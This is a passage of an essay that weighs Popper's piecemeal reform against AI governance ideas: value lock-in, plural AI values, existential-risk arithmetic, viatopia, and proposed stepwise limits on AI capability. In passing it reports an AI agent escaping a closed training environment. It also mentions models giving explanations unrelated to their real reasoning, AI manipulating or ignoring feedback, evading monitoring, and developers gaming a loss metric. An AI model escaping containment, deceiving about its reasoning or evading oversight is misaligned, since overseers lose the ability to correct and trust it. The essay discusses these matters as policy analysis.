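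Popper could hardly object to every kind of lock-in, though. If a majority can vote to abolish elections, one bad vote may end a society's ability to correct its mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They acknowledge that building such an institution might require some of the same procedures as locking in a narrower set of values. Anyone who gained control of it could then use those procedures to block changes from the approved sources too.

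### Plural and revisable values for AI systems

AI developers already have to decide what values to give their systems, and whose. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information. One of their main examples of this assumption is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should be guided by what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster. They reply that some disagreements persist however much education and time people have, and that anyone who tries to implement a single vision risks coercing those who don't share it.

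Leibo and colleagues would rather have many specialised systems. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an AI that helps comedy writers but out of place from one that gives technical support. Different communities would shape the systems they used, within broader limits. The systems would keep adapting as people approved or disapproved of their behaviour, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them. Leibo and colleagues hope that dispersing power this way would prevent any person or AI from dominating the rest. For an AI strong enough to manipulate or ignore the feedback, they call for decentralised feedback that becomes stronger under attack, but they don't explain how to build it, and without it their proposal offers little protection against a singleton.

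Popper would have liked the dispersed power and the trial and error, but Leibo and colleagues don't cite him. They take their central image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt. They also go further than Popper could have accepted, regarding standards of evidence as products of particular cultures and pointing out that some cultures rank sacred values above survival. But Popper's piecemeal reform depends on people agreeing about which evils are worst and whether a reform has reduced them.

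Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that fixed values are not enough to keep a highly autonomous AI aligned. Records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no formula can rank every outcome correctly. An AI also changes the world it acts in, and this changes what its instructions mean. For instance, developers might train a model to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. A more capable model might give clear and convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answers.

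The point about meaning is also a problem for lock-in, because an institution could preserve an instruction perfectly but no longer know how to apply it. To deal with this, it could consult the original AI, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, or try to stop the world from changing.

Spizzirri accepts written values but objects to "closure", when those values stop changing in response to the process they govern. One example is Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Developers can revise the principles and retrain the model, but Spizzirri says this only replaces one "dead snapshot" with a newer one. Spizzirri accepts fixed values for limited tools under outside supervision, but wants autonomous systems to keep developing their values, and the concepts behind them, by interacting with people.

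Spizzirri draws on David Hume and Isaiah Berlin and, like Leibo and colleagues, does not cite Popper. Popper's advice seems to conflict with Spizzirri's position and to favour periodic revision over constant change. Developers who train a model on fixed principles, test it and then revise the principles are working much as a piecemeal reformer would. If a model's values changed all the time, it would be much harder to tell which change had caused which behaviour, and people could manipulate it. Spizzirri recognises the danger of manipulation, and also worries that the rules for monitoring such an AI could become closed. Periodic revision avoids some of these problems, but only while people can still retrain the model and are willing to admit that the old principles were wrong.

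## Can piecemeal reform work when a mistake may be irreversible?

In the 1940 lecture that leontrolski reproduced, Popper wrote that in everything concerning the world we live in "we can only learn by trial and error". He had taxes and insurance schemes in mind. People can learn this way only if somebody survives the mistake, so they may not get another chance with a technology that could kill everybody.

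In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that experience with ordinary disasters is a poor guide to existential risks. Chernobyl, the two world wars and the AIDS epidemic were terrible for the people they struck, but others survived and could change their habits and institutions. After an existential catastrophe, he wrote, there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage is unworkable. He called for foresight and decisive preventive action, even if it required moral and economic sacrifices.

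Small risks add up over repeated trials. Suppose that each trial of a technology has a probability *p* of causing an unrecoverable error, and that the trials are independent. The chance of surviving *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of surviving 100 trials is about 37 percent. If *p* is 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving 100 trials is about 90 percent, but it falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 trials. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

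The calculation assumes that people learn nothing from the trials they survive, which Popper would have disputed. If the risk started at 1 percent and each trial taught them enough to cut the next trial's risk by a tenth, they would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving all 100, and almost no further risk after that. So the chance of survival depends heavily on whether survivable mistakes teach people how to avoid fatal ones.

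Small steps can still carry large risks. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who modified the mousepox virus to make a contraceptive for controlling mice. Like the reforms Popper recommended, the project was a modest attempt to deal with one problem. The researchers accidentally created a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and about half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but a similar change might make smallpox deadlier, and the researchers cannot take back their published work.

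Bostrom's alternative is difficult too, because it relies on foresight. When he ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might die out, he put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Badly programmed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, came fourth, just behind the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, and probably few researchers would choose it today. But he also wrote that respect for national sovereignty does not excuse failing to act against a major existential risk, and a government that acted on a mistaken forecast could do enormous harm.

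### Is viatopia a third position?

MacAskill also thinks piecemeal reform is insufficient for the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive at once. In the essay that explains his idea of viatopia, he names Popper's piecemeal engineering and equates it with "protopianism", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly. He describes it as rejecting any overall view of where society should go and solving the most urgent problems one by one. He sees much in its favour, but doubts it can help us decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow down and invest in wisdom and security. He argues that it either gives no answer or encourages us to take quick gains at the expense of the long term.

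This is a little unfair to Popper, who allowed reformers to keep an ideal in mind and did give them a way to rank problems by how badly people suffer from them. But his ranking works poorly here. People with cancer can tell us that they are suffering, but nobody is yet suffering from a future catastrophe. A reformer who looked only at present misery would speed up. Popper's condition that mistakes must be correctable might lead the same reformer to slow down, and Popper never explains which consideration should take priority.

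MacAskill rejects utopianism as firmly as Popper did. He points out that every generation has been confident it knew what a perfect society would look like, and that its descendants have found obvious faults in that vision. He therefore looks for a good intermediate state that society could reach without knowing its final goal, much as people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where they should end up.

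The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes similar goods for a whole society, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants society to keep many futures open, and to organise reflection and debate so that better arguments win over time. The long reflection would be one possible kind of viatopia.

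A commenter on the essay replied that piecemeal reformers plausibly want the same goods, and asked when the two approaches would recommend different actions. Ownership of other planets might be a clearer example than the speed of AI, where Popper's condition already gives a reason for caution. Hardly anyone suffers today from the lack of good rules about who owns other planets, so a reformer looking for urgent evils would leave the issue alone. Someone aiming for viatopia would want rules early, because it might be impossible to dislodge whoever got there first. Even here Popper could partly agree, since he wanted international institutions to prevent wars before they began.

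The two approaches differ more clearly in their final aims. In a peaceful democracy that had abolished poverty and could still correct its mistakes, Popper would want policy to address any remaining suffering and otherwise let people look for happiness in their own way. MacAskill would also ask whether the society was on track for a near-best future, and he thinks a very pleasant society could still miss most of what is possible. He might therefore support sacrifices to change its direction even if nobody in it was unhappy. For the next few decades, viatopia looks to me like Popper's open society with more advance planning, but its final aim is closer to the utopians'.

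Viatopia also leaves open which institutions would get us there. The same commenter suggested competitive markets, with more than one superintelligence and taxes on harmful side effects. Another commenter replied that an efficient market can still leave one person doing very well and 8 billion in misery, so a lot depends on redistribution. People would presumably have to settle these questions piecemeal, through individual taxes and antitrust laws.

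### Changing several things at once

Alexander argues that Popper was wrong to reject large-scale social engineering, and that his contrast between solving individual problems and reconstructing the whole of society is a false dichotomy. Some problems are so entangled that solving one makes another better or worse. A reformer can consider such a group of problems together and leave the rest of society alone, which Alexander calls multifaceted social engineering.

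Alexander explains the advantage of changing several policies at once with an idea from evolutionary biology, the fitness landscape. Each point on the landscape is a combination of policies, and its height shows how well society does under them. A piecemeal reformer always walks uphill and usually ends up on a nearby hill, even if there is a much higher mountain across the valley. To take an invented example, suppose a town scores 10. Building homes on cheap land far outside it would lower the score to 8, because the residents couldn't get to work, and building a railway to the empty land would lower it to 7. Doing both would raise it to 15, but someone who judged each project separately would reject both.

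Alexander's historical examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Both leaders had a vision of the society they wanted and enthusiastic public support, but neither planned every detail or tried to rebuild everything at once. Popper could claim some of these reforms as examples of his own method, since he listed "anti-depression budgeting" among his blueprints for single institutions.

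Other people could also reverse parts of these programmes. The US Supreme Court struck down one of the New Deal's main laws in 1935. After Attlee lost power, the Conservatives sold most of the steel industry back to private owners and kept the National Health Service. These very large reforms were easier to correct than a small experiment with a virus might be. Alexander's examples are good evidence that a change's size doesn't always determine whether it can be reversed, although Popper tended to assume that small changes are reversible and sweeping ones are not.

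Alexander accepts that a large step may make conditions worse for a while, because he thinks the expected benefit justifies it. That is reasonable if people can turn back, but it doesn't show that large steps are safe when a mistake may be final. Reformers don't know in advance which steps would lead to a mistake they can't undo.

### How far Popper's own condition helps

A defender of Popper can answer Bostrom by pointing to the condition that a trial's damage be limited and correctable. A trial that might kill everybody fails this condition, however modest it looks, so a consistent piecemeal engineer would refuse to run it. If a dangerous project can't be avoided, the engineer would divide it into small steps, test the results of each and make sure somebody has the power to stop the project.

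People can also test an idea without acting on it. Popper later said that we can let our theories die in our place. Before the first atomic test, for example, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists couldn't safely check this by experiment, so they did calculations, which indicated that it wouldn't happen. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because he judges risk by what people had reason to believe at the time. The calculations could have been wrong too, but they rested on well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparably reliable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

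AI developers depend heavily on experiments with weaker systems, much as Popper's engineer builds a model of an engine before the engine itself. But Popper thought such experience supports large plans only within the range of what has been tested. A developer who has tested ten systems that could not escape a closed environment has learned rather little about the first one that can.

This defence gives much less guidance when doing nothing is also irreversible. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, an untested attempt to deflect it might be the only chance of survival. Delaying AI that could cure diseases would also lead to deaths, although humanity would survive the delay. When acting and waiting could both end in catastrophe, people can't use a rule against irreversible gambles to choose between them. Somebody has to estimate which is more dangerous, which requires the kind of forecast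 that Popper distrusted.

Competition causes a different problem, because a careful developer can stop its own trials but not anyone else's. Suppose ten developers each run 100 trials, each trial has a 0.1 percent risk of an unrecoverable error, and any such error would be fatal for everybody. The chance of surviving all 1,000 trials is back to 37 percent. If one developer runs none of its trials, the chance rises only to 41 percent.

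The developers would need an agreement, or an authority that could restrain them all. Foreseeing the danger may not be enough to produce either. Bostrom notes that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. Popper supported international institutions to prevent war, so he could hardly object to such an authority in principle, but a body able to stop every developer in the world would have some of the concentrated power he feared.

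### A proposal for stepwise limits on AI

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits they could loosen in stages. This is an example of stepwise control, though nothing suggests that they took the idea from Popper. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that developers should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their main reason, quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding.

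The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. In September, OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its strongest models because an AI agent had got out of a closed training environment. People could still learn from that mistake, but Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

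The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen if they didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit can be real even if people may revise it later. But if developers decide for themselves when their safeguards are adequate, they can loosen the limits whenever it suits them.

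Any such scheme also needs a way to measure how large a step is. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, explains that the logarithm of this score is essentially "pretraining loss", a measure of the model's errors after the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text. He quotes someone at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is a better guide than computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of it.

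Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what a model gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

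A limit based on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to Kaplan's figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3. GPT-4o and o1, also from OpenAI, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Soviet factories exploited a bad measure in a similar way by making their chandeliers heavier. A limit on pretraining alone might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend.

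These are strong objections to using loss alone, but Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who first suggested using loss, had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two directly affect error correction. If a model can evade monitoring, people may not notice a mistake, and if research is moving very fast, they have less time to correct it.

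Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to gain some of that time with a pledge that Reece quotes. Under the pledge, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Researchers might find an obvious fault in two weeks, but a fault that took months to appear could already have affected the model's successors. The pledge also binds only Anthropic. If nine of the ten developers in the earlier illustration stopped and the tenth continued with a 1 percent risk per trial, the chance of surviving its next 100 trials would still be only 37 percent.
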